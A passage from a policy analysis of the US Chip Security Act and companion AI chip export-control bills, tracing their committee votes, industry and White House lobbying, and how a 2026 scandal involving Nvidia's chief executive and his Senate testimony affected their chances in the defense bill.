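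David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, urged Republican senators to take the GAIN AI Act out of their defense bill. The administration worried that the measure would interfere with its strategy of selling American chips around the world and with recent deals on sales to China, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The Senate passed the measure anyway. Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reported that the House version of the defense bill had no equivalent, so the measure's survival depended on the final negotiations.

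Nvidia lobbied against the act, arguing that it would limit competition and that American customers were already getting the chips they wanted. On December 3, 2025, Jensen Huang spoke to reporters outside Speaker Mike Johnson's office. News broke by that evening that negotiators had dropped the measure. *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a Bloomberg account carried by TTNews, describes the decision as a major win for the company. The White House had also lobbied against the measure, so it is hard to tell how much Nvidia influenced the result.

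Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have given them priority over Chinese buyers when purchasing chips. The Chip Security Act offers big cloud companies no such advantage and would require them to account for the chips in their foreign data centers.

The GAIN AI Act had some effect after Congress dropped it. In *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), Banks says that the administration put the act's core principles into the January 2026 rule on H200 sales. The rule's condition about American customers' orders resembles the act, but BIS could remove that condition without asking Congress.

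### The committee vote

The Super Micro indictment in March 2026 gave the Chip Security Act new momentum. On March 20, Cotton and Huizenga wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the case and asked him to start applying some of the bill's provisions without waiting for Congress (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick*, 2026). The request implies they thought Commerce already had at least some of the necessary powers. A law could still force the department to act, and would be harder for a later administration to undo.

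Six days later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 3447 in a recorded vote of 42 to 0, according to the Office of Congressman Bill Huizenga's *UNANIMOUS*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) instead reported a voice vote, and linked the bill's new urgency to the indictment. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the committee, said exporters needed confidence that their chips would not reach the Chinese military.

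The committee voted on a softer text than the one Huizenga had introduced. Members who doubted that every chip should carry a location check could support a version that let Commerce accept inspections instead. The unanimous vote therefore shows broad agreement that the government should detect smuggling, but it is weaker evidence of support for a strict tracking requirement.

The committee also approved the other two chip bills that spring and winter, by less comfortable margins.

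| Bill | What it would do | Committee vote in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and give Congress more say over other sales | 42 to 2, January 21 |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to detect whether exported chips have been diverted | 42 to 0, March 26 |
| MATCH Act | Press allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China | 36 to 8, April 22 |

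### Supporters outside Congress

The bill drew an unusual mix of supporters outside Congress. FDD Action, which lobbies for a tougher policy toward China, endorsed it the day before the committee vote. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also supports it, as does Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed all three chip bills in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* (Rocco).

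Conservative groups also backed the bills over the summer. On August 27, American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation wrote to Speaker Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise, asking them to keep the three bills in the final defense bill. In its summary of the letter, American Compass argued that China was exploiting gaps in the export controls. The House leaders could block the bills and might listen to conservatives more readily than to AI safety groups.

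### The House leaves it out again

In late June 2026, Huizenga tried again to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill, this time the fiscal year 2027 version, H.R. 8800. On July 20 the Rules Committee approved more than 300 amendments for the floor and blocked hundreds of others, according to E&E News' *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments*. The list of amendments in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* includes only one from Huizenga, on sharing missile technology with Australia and Britain, and only one from Foster, on tracing nuclear material.

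That list has no chip security amendment, though it skips number 43. In their August letter, the conservative groups asked House leaders to accept provisions from the Senate's package, which removes most of the remaining doubt. The House almost certainly passed its defense bill without the Chip Security Act. The vote was 216 to 212 on July 22, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached* (2026).

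The narrow margin, which had little to do with chips, shows how difficult it had become to use the defense bill to pass other measures. Almost all Democrats voted against a package that could have included a measure many of them supported. Republican leaders could lose very few of their own members' votes and still pass the bill, so they had reason to keep out anything the White House disliked.

### Three bills in the Senate's package

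The bill did much better in the Senate. On July 14, news broke that Wicker's manager's amendment would include all three chip bills. Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, had led the push for them, according to *Tech* (2026), a news report reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. As a concession, the AI OVERWATCH Act's ban on sales of the most advanced chips was cut from two years to 18 months.

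The bill's place in the package meant that Wicker accepted it and that its sponsors might not need a separate vote. It also linked the Chip Security Act with two measures that were more contentious. The Dutch government, for example, objected to one of them, the MATCH Act, on behalf of ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. Negotiators could still keep one bill and drop the others, but the three were now likely to be discussed together.

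The same afternoon, Senate Democrats voted against starting debate on the defense bill because they opposed the war with Iran and the package's cost. Some of the chip bills' strongest supporters were Democrats. Without enough Democratic votes, Republicans couldn't bring Wicker's package to the floor, and the chip bills were delayed too.

Within days, Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said China rejected "inserting negative content about China" into the legislation and warned against "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains, Chow reported. Liu was responding to all three bills, but the warning about supply chains fits the MATCH Act best, because a location check wouldn't stop a legal shipment unless the buyer refused to allow it.

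### Lobbying and the White House

Before the Senate could vote on the defense bill, groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council asked congressional leaders to keep the Chip Security Act out of it, in a letter dated September 3, 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The council's members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was a notable exception to the industry's campaign, Roll Call reported, citing Axios.

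Companies can oppose a bill through a trade association without putting their own names on every argument. The letter is good evidence that Nvidia's and AMD's main lobbying group wanted the Chip Security Act removed, but it doesn't show how hard either company pushed.

Nvidia was probably more concerned about the bill's effect on its other markets than on its legal sales to China. Roll Call reported that H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of the company's data center revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The Chip Security Act would apply to exports everywhere, including to customers in Europe and the Persian Gulf that Nvidia could already supply. A small loss of trust or a short delay in those markets could cost the company more than losing its H200 business in China.

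The White House's position was less clear. In mid-July, the news report on Banks' site noted that the administration had not publicly given its views on the three bills. By late August, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that the bills faced opposition from the White House and the industry. The report did not distinguish among the bills, and the White House had more obvious reasons to dislike the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would limit the president's freedom to approve chip sales. The administration could have opposed the package while having few objections to location checks.

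Democrats made the dispute more public in September, when Chinese leader Xi Jinping visited Washington. On September 23, Schumer, Warren and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, held a news conference to press for votes on the chip legislation. Schumer accused Trump of negotiating away export controls. A White House spokesperson replied that the administration had put in place "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history." Schumer was already supporting the bills about two months before the allegations about Huang.

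### Where the bill stood at the end of October

At the end of October 2026, S. 1705 was still in the Senate Banking Committee, and H.R. 3447 had passed its committee but not the full House. The House had passed a defense bill without the Chip Security Act. The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own defense bill, and Wicker had proposed adding a package that included the chip measures. The full Senate had not voted on the bill or the package. Roll Call had reported in September that the defense bill would remain stalled until after the November elections.

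On paper, the Chip Security Act was in a slightly weaker position than the GAIN AI Act a year earlier, which the full Senate had passed before negotiators dropped it. Its advantages were a unanimous vote in a House committee and a text that already included many concessions to the industry. It still needed House leaders to accept a measure they had twice left out, and the White House not to insist on removing it. Tim Scott, whose Banking Committee had held the Senate bill since May 2025, had not signaled support.

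## The Nvidia allegations and the push to pass the bill

At the end of October 2026, the Chip Security Act was stalled. Five weeks later, House and Senate leaders had agreed to put it into the annual defense bill, and Tim Scott, whose Banking Committee had held the Senate version for a year and a half, had endorsed it. A scandal over Nvidia's chief executive broke during those five weeks. The central allegations are unproven, and most concern things no location check could detect.

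### The allegations and the answers to them

In early November the New York Times reported that Jensen Huang had been in a romantic relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. Huang admitted to an affair on November 8, and news reports identified the woman as Alice Huang, an executive at Megaspeed, the Singapore neocloud under US investigation, according to Mollenkamp.

Reuters reported that US authorities suspect Alice Huang of spying for the Chinese government and suspect Megaspeed of helping China get restricted chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes the officials' claim about her more narrowly, as contact with a Chinese spy agency.

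Huang later told senators that he had never given her sensitive information about Nvidia and did not believe she was a spy. He conceded that he had not told Nvidia's board or the government about the relationship, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He dated the affair from late 2024 to late 2025 or early 2026, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. The dates matter to export policy because Nvidia sold to Megaspeed until June 2025.

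Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or the company's secrets, and that its inquiry would examine all available information, AsiaOne reported. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. China's foreign ministry called the spying allegation "purely unsubstantiated and directed at smearing China", according to *US lawmakers' China chip push over Nvidia CEO's personal controversy* (Deng, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. President Trump said on November 9 that the FBI was looking into the matter and that he supported Huang.

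A Justice Department official has since said that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The department is still investigating Megaspeed. The official's statement also may not mean that anyone has looked hard. When Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Huang whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about chip smuggling, he answered, "Not that I recall."

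### Schumer's three bills, and a fourth

On November 9 Warren and her Republican colleague Jim Banks said in a joint statement that Huang's admission made their national security concerns "even more urgent". The next day Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer called on Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. Representative Bill Foster, who leads the House version of the Chip Security Act with Bill Huizenga, wrote that it was "time to get it across the finish line", according to The Straits Times. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, wanted chip restrictions in the defense bill too.

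The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to stop a license for other advanced chips, Faisal reported. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, and would give allied governments 150 days to bring their own export controls into line.

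Some lawmakers added a fourth measure, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department tools to stop Chinese firms from renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centers. A BIS rule in force since November 19 already restricts large rentals, so a statute might mainly make that policy harder to reverse. The AI Overwatch Act also contains remote access language backed by Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican.

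The bills are easiest to tell apart by what a Chinese company might try to do.

| What the company tries | Which bill deals with it |
|---|---|
| Buy Blackwell chips openly from Nvidia | AI Overwatch Act |
| Get Blackwell chips through a middleman in Malaysia | Chip Security Act |
| Rent Blackwell chips in a Malaysian data center | Remote Access Security Act, and part of the AI Overwatch Act |
| Have comparable chips made in China on Dutch machines | MATCH Act |

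The Chip Security Act is the only one of the four bills that doesn't determine what anyone may sell, rent or service. If Congress passed it alone, BIS could still approve Blackwell sales to China. The AI Overwatch Act alone would stop Nvidia from openly selling those chips to China, but it would not help the government detect trading companies that sold them there secretly.

A firm ban on Blackwell sales would probably also raise the price that Chinese buyers pay smugglers, which would make detection under the Chip Security Act more valuable. Someone who thinks the United States should sell China more chips can still support the act, and Senator Cotton partly presented it that way in 2025. In November, however, nearly every statement from Congress treated the two bills as one package against China.

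### From the resignation to the House interview

Huang resigned on November 12. The same day, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that he favored limiting China's access to advanced chips and saw "a developing consensus in Congress." His support mattered because House leaders had left the Chip Security Act out of two defense bills in a row. But Johnson was talking about export limits in general, which fits the AI Overwatch Act better than it fits location verification.

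Lawmakers were also losing patience with the Commerce Department. They criticized Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the administration's refusal to put dozens of Chinese companies on a trade blacklist, and over whether the government was properly overseeing Nvidia's exports. Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that senior White House officials were discussing whether to push Lutnick out. Yet lawmakers who thought him too lenient were about to leave nearly every important decision under the Chip Security Act to the Secretary of Commerce. The June text lets his department choose between a demanding location check and a signed statement.

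The scandal affected the market before it led to any law. Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies tried to rent more Nvidia computing power outside China because they feared Washington would soon cut off their access. BIS cut off that access a week later, at least for large rentals.

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on November 23, eleven days after he resigned. Trump had pushed for his return and has acknowledged that a falling stock market was one reason. The next day Schumer wrote that Huang had "shipped extremely advanced chips to China, violating US export control law", according to AsiaOne's *Schumer accuses Nvidia CEO of violating US export control law* (2026). Neither Nvidia nor the White House immediately commented.

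Schumer's accusation goes well beyond the public evidence. Prosecutors have charged people who allegedly bought servers from Nvidia's partners under false pretenses, as well as a co-founder of one of those partners, but in the smuggling cases made public so far they have not accused Huang or Nvidia of shipping restricted chips to China. The accusation is also a poor argument for the Chip Security Act. If a chief executive were knowingly sending chips to China, Congress would not want to rely on his company's tracking software or signed attestations to detect it. The bill makes more sense if Nvidia is telling the truth and doesn't know where its chips end up.

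Republicans also criticized the reinstatement. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota told CNBC, "We might even have to put a babysitter on Jensen Huang". McCormick said Congress should find out what happened and then strengthen the controls.

On November 30 Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring software. The timing was probably deliberate, since Huang was due to face House investigators the next day and could cite the announcement. However, Nvidia had already been testing and expanding the software for a year.

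Members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the select committee on China interviewed Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on December 1 and questioned Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, the next day. The Korea Times, which carried an Associated Press report, described the two men's testimony as contradictory.

### What Huang told the Senate

The Senate Banking Committee's hearing on December 3 was officially about oversight of export controls, but much of it was about the affair. Huang also gave his fullest public account of how Nvidia's chips reach China.

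Huang said that, "regretfully", he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia's chips inside. NPR called this his first public acknowledgment of something he had long denied. He blamed a complicated supply chain, in which Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who build them into servers and sell those to data centers and cloud companies. He said the smuggling happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer."

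That explanation is consistent with the known cases. Alan Hao Hsu, for example, bought his chips from Lenovo. Huang offered the complexity as a reason Nvidia could not be expected to know, but a senator could just as easily take it as a reason that somebody should know, which is close to the argument for the bill. The June text would let Commerce question every company in that chain.

In his opening statement, which was more carefully worded, Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer that it thought "was diverting or would divert" them to China. A company can meet that standard without investigating its customers closely, since it only has to avoid selling to those it already suspects. This is one reason to want evidence that doesn't depend on the seller's beliefs.

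The testimony about Megaspeed was the most useful part for designing a location check. Huang said that servers often sit in their boxes for weeks or months after they reach a data center. Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed to inspect its shipments and came to suspect that the company didn't want them to see inside every box. Teter then put Megaspeed on a list of companies that Nvidia would not sell to.

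A ping could not have settled the question, because a boxed server can't reply. But the refusal was itself a warning sign, and a deadline for installing the chips would have given someone a reason to demand an explanation.

Nvidia's list had a limited effect because Megaspeed could still buy from server makers. A report to BIS might have affected those sellers where Nvidia's own decision did not, but Huizenga's June text lets Commerce decide whether to require such reports. A report might have added little in this case, since the government was already investigating Megaspeed, but one about a less conspicuous customer might alert BIS to a problem it didn't know about.

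News accounts differ on when Huang learned of the suspicions. NPR reported him saying that he first learned in 2024 of a US investigation into Megaspeed. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reported him saying that he first became aware in 2025 that the company might be diverting chips. Both can be accurate if he knew of the investigation before he took it seriously. But if the 2024 date is right, he already knew about an investigation in May 2025, when he told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. An investigation isn't proof, so he could defend his Taipei remark as literally true, but senators did not find that reassuring.

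Huang said that Nvidia had still found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and that he did not believe it had done so. He said Nvidia was investigating Megaspeed and its affiliates, some of which Nvidia had learned about from the press.

Huang noted that some customers or countries might not accept Fleet Intelligence. The bill could face the same problem, since a government that refuses Nvidia's software might also refuse pings from an American landmark server.

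Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about companies that rent out computing power to customers who may have links to the Chinese military. Huang replied that those users were not Nvidia's customers, and that identifying them was "a real problem for the world". Checking a chip's location wouldn't help identify who is renting its computing power.

Nvidia's position on the legislation is less clear than it was a year ago. Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, then asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment, according to Faisal. Banks seems to have meant the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia helped defeat in 2025, or its successor, the AI Overwatch Act. Both are separate from the Chip Security Act, and the exchange does not amount to an endorsement of any bill. Huang still argued for selling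 older generations of chips abroad where the government allows it. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called his position "totally unacceptable".

### Scott's endorsement and the state of the defense bill

Scott endorsed the chip measures shortly before he opened the hearing. Politico, as quoted by Political Wire, called the endorsement significant and reported that he had signaled his support "for the first time". His committee handles export controls, so his objection could have given negotiators an easy reason to drop the bills. Faisal described him as the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed.

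Scott's opening statement suggests his reasons. He listed chip smuggling, middlemen in third countries and remote access as ways around the controls, and said of chips going to China that "that door must be slammed shut", according to the *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). He also asked whether American companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". He told Huang that his moral failings were his own and that the committee's business was national security.

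Negotiators had not yet released the final text, but Faisal, citing Bloomberg, wrote on December 4 that it could come out that week. According to his summary, the Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring" for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. If the "or" is accurate, the negotiators kept the flexible approach of the 2026 versions, which let Commerce accept an inventory instead of a technical check on the chip. The summary is too brief to show whether companies must report failed checks.

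Warren told her colleagues that under the bill, "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". That was roughly true of Cotton's bill in May 2025. If the final text resembles the June amendment, Commerce could comply without tagging any chips, and some of the bill's supporters may vote for it without realizing this.

The negotiations have already softened the MATCH Act, so agreement to include a bill does not mean agreement on every clause. Companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. An earlier version of the bill would have banned this work.

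After the text comes out, both chambers have to pass it and the president has to sign it. The House passed its own defense bill in July by four votes, with almost all Democrats opposed, and Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's bill over the Iran war and the cost. The chip measures might now win over some Democrats, but those disputes remain. Congress also changes hands in early January. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The next Congress might well pass the chip measures, since Schumer and Warren are among their strongest supporters, but the deadlines for Commerce would start later.

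Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing, according to Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026), published on the day of the hearing. He gave no separate figure for the Chip Security Act. Its chances look better than 65% given Scott's approval and an agreement among the leaders, although negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act at about this point in the process a year earlier.

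### Where the White House stands

The White House did not comment when Reuters asked about the bills in the week of Schumer's call. On December 3 a spokesperson, Matthew Middleton, told Newsweek that the administration had consistently said the most advanced chips should go to American companies, "not Chinese shell companies". He did not say whether the administration supported a law to enforce that.

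Trump's own comments that day were about Huang: he wrote that the government's investigation of Nvidia "should be strong, tough, and concise", and that Huang should be free to carry on if it found nothing important, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026).

A report in August said that the White House opposed the chip package, without distinguishing among the bills. The White House has been silent since then, which could mean that it has accepted the bills or is working against them privately, as it did with the GAIN AI Act before its opposition became public. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bills, argued in November that the remaining hurdle was winning White House support. He thought it would now be "costly for the White House to back Nvidia in a fight with Congress". Steinhauser expects a bargain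 in which Trump gets Huang back at Nvidia, which has already happened, and lawmakers get more control over chips.

Democrats have another reason to want the rules written into law. At the hearing, Huang confirmed a $25 million donation toward Trump's White House ballroom, made a couple of months before the administration allowed H200 sales to China. Trump also holds millions of dollars of Nvidia stock. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments and denies any conflict of interest. The timing of the donation doesn't show that it influenced the decision, but a lawmaker who suspects it did would get more from the AI Overwatch Act, which lets Congress block sales, than from the Chip Security Act, whose requirements the Commerce Secretary can waive after giving notice.

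### How much the scandal changed

The bill had considerable support before Alice Huang was publicly known. By mid-July, a committee had approved it unanimously and it had a place in the Senate's defense package, and Schumer was pressing for a vote in September. Warren had invited Huang to testify about export controls in June, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

The measure lacked the agreement of the people who could remove it, and the GAIN AI Act had failed a year earlier for the same reason. In November, Johnson spoke in favor of export limits and Nvidia announced that it would require tracking. On December 3, Scott, who had been silent, endorsed the measure. Most likely, the scandal had made it embarrassing to be seen taking Nvidia's side. It probably persuaded few people that location checks work better than they had thought in October.

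The scandal was not the only reason for the push to pass the bill. In the same weeks, reporters found that Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center, which would have been damaging even if Huang had never met Alice Huang. Super Micro's contractor had pleaded guilty in October. But the scandal drew attention to this evidence, and without the scandal Huang might not have spent a morning testifying under oath about how Nvidia's chips get to China.

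Chinese commentators see the sequence differently. Chen Hong of East China Normal University told the Global Times that lawmakers were turning "an unresolved personal matter into political leverage for expanding technological containment". Deng adds that the episode may give Washington another justification for policies it was already pursuing.

Warren and Banks cited Huang's private life as a reason to pass their bills, and Senator Ruben Gallego asked "how much the Chinese spy influenced CEO Jensen's decision", as though the spying were established. Warren herself said at the hearing that the main questions were not about whom Huang had slept with.

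But the complaint is also weaker because the policies came first. Congress wrote the Chip Security Act in response to smuggling, and the evidence of smuggling comes from court cases, guilty pleas and company records. Legislators can learn very little from the allegations about Alice Huang when deciding whether to vote for the bill. Even if she had no connection to Chinese intelligence, Hsu would still have shipped chips through New York under false labels, and BIS would still have trouble finding out where a server goes after delivery. If every allegation about her is true, a location check still could not have revealed the relationship or stopped anyone from passing on a secret, though it might have caught missing servers at Megaspeed, if there were any.

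Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, raised a different concern in the same article. He warned that the case could reinforce a habit of treating anyone with connections to China as a potential spy, and could put technology executives of Chinese origin under suspicion because of their ancestry. The Global Times has its own reasons to print that, but the worry is reasonable, and it applies to the bill because Commerce would decide which foreign companies are reliable enough to vouch for their own chips and which need inspectors. Commerce could fairly base that decision on ownership records and a history of failed checks, but not on a manager's surname.
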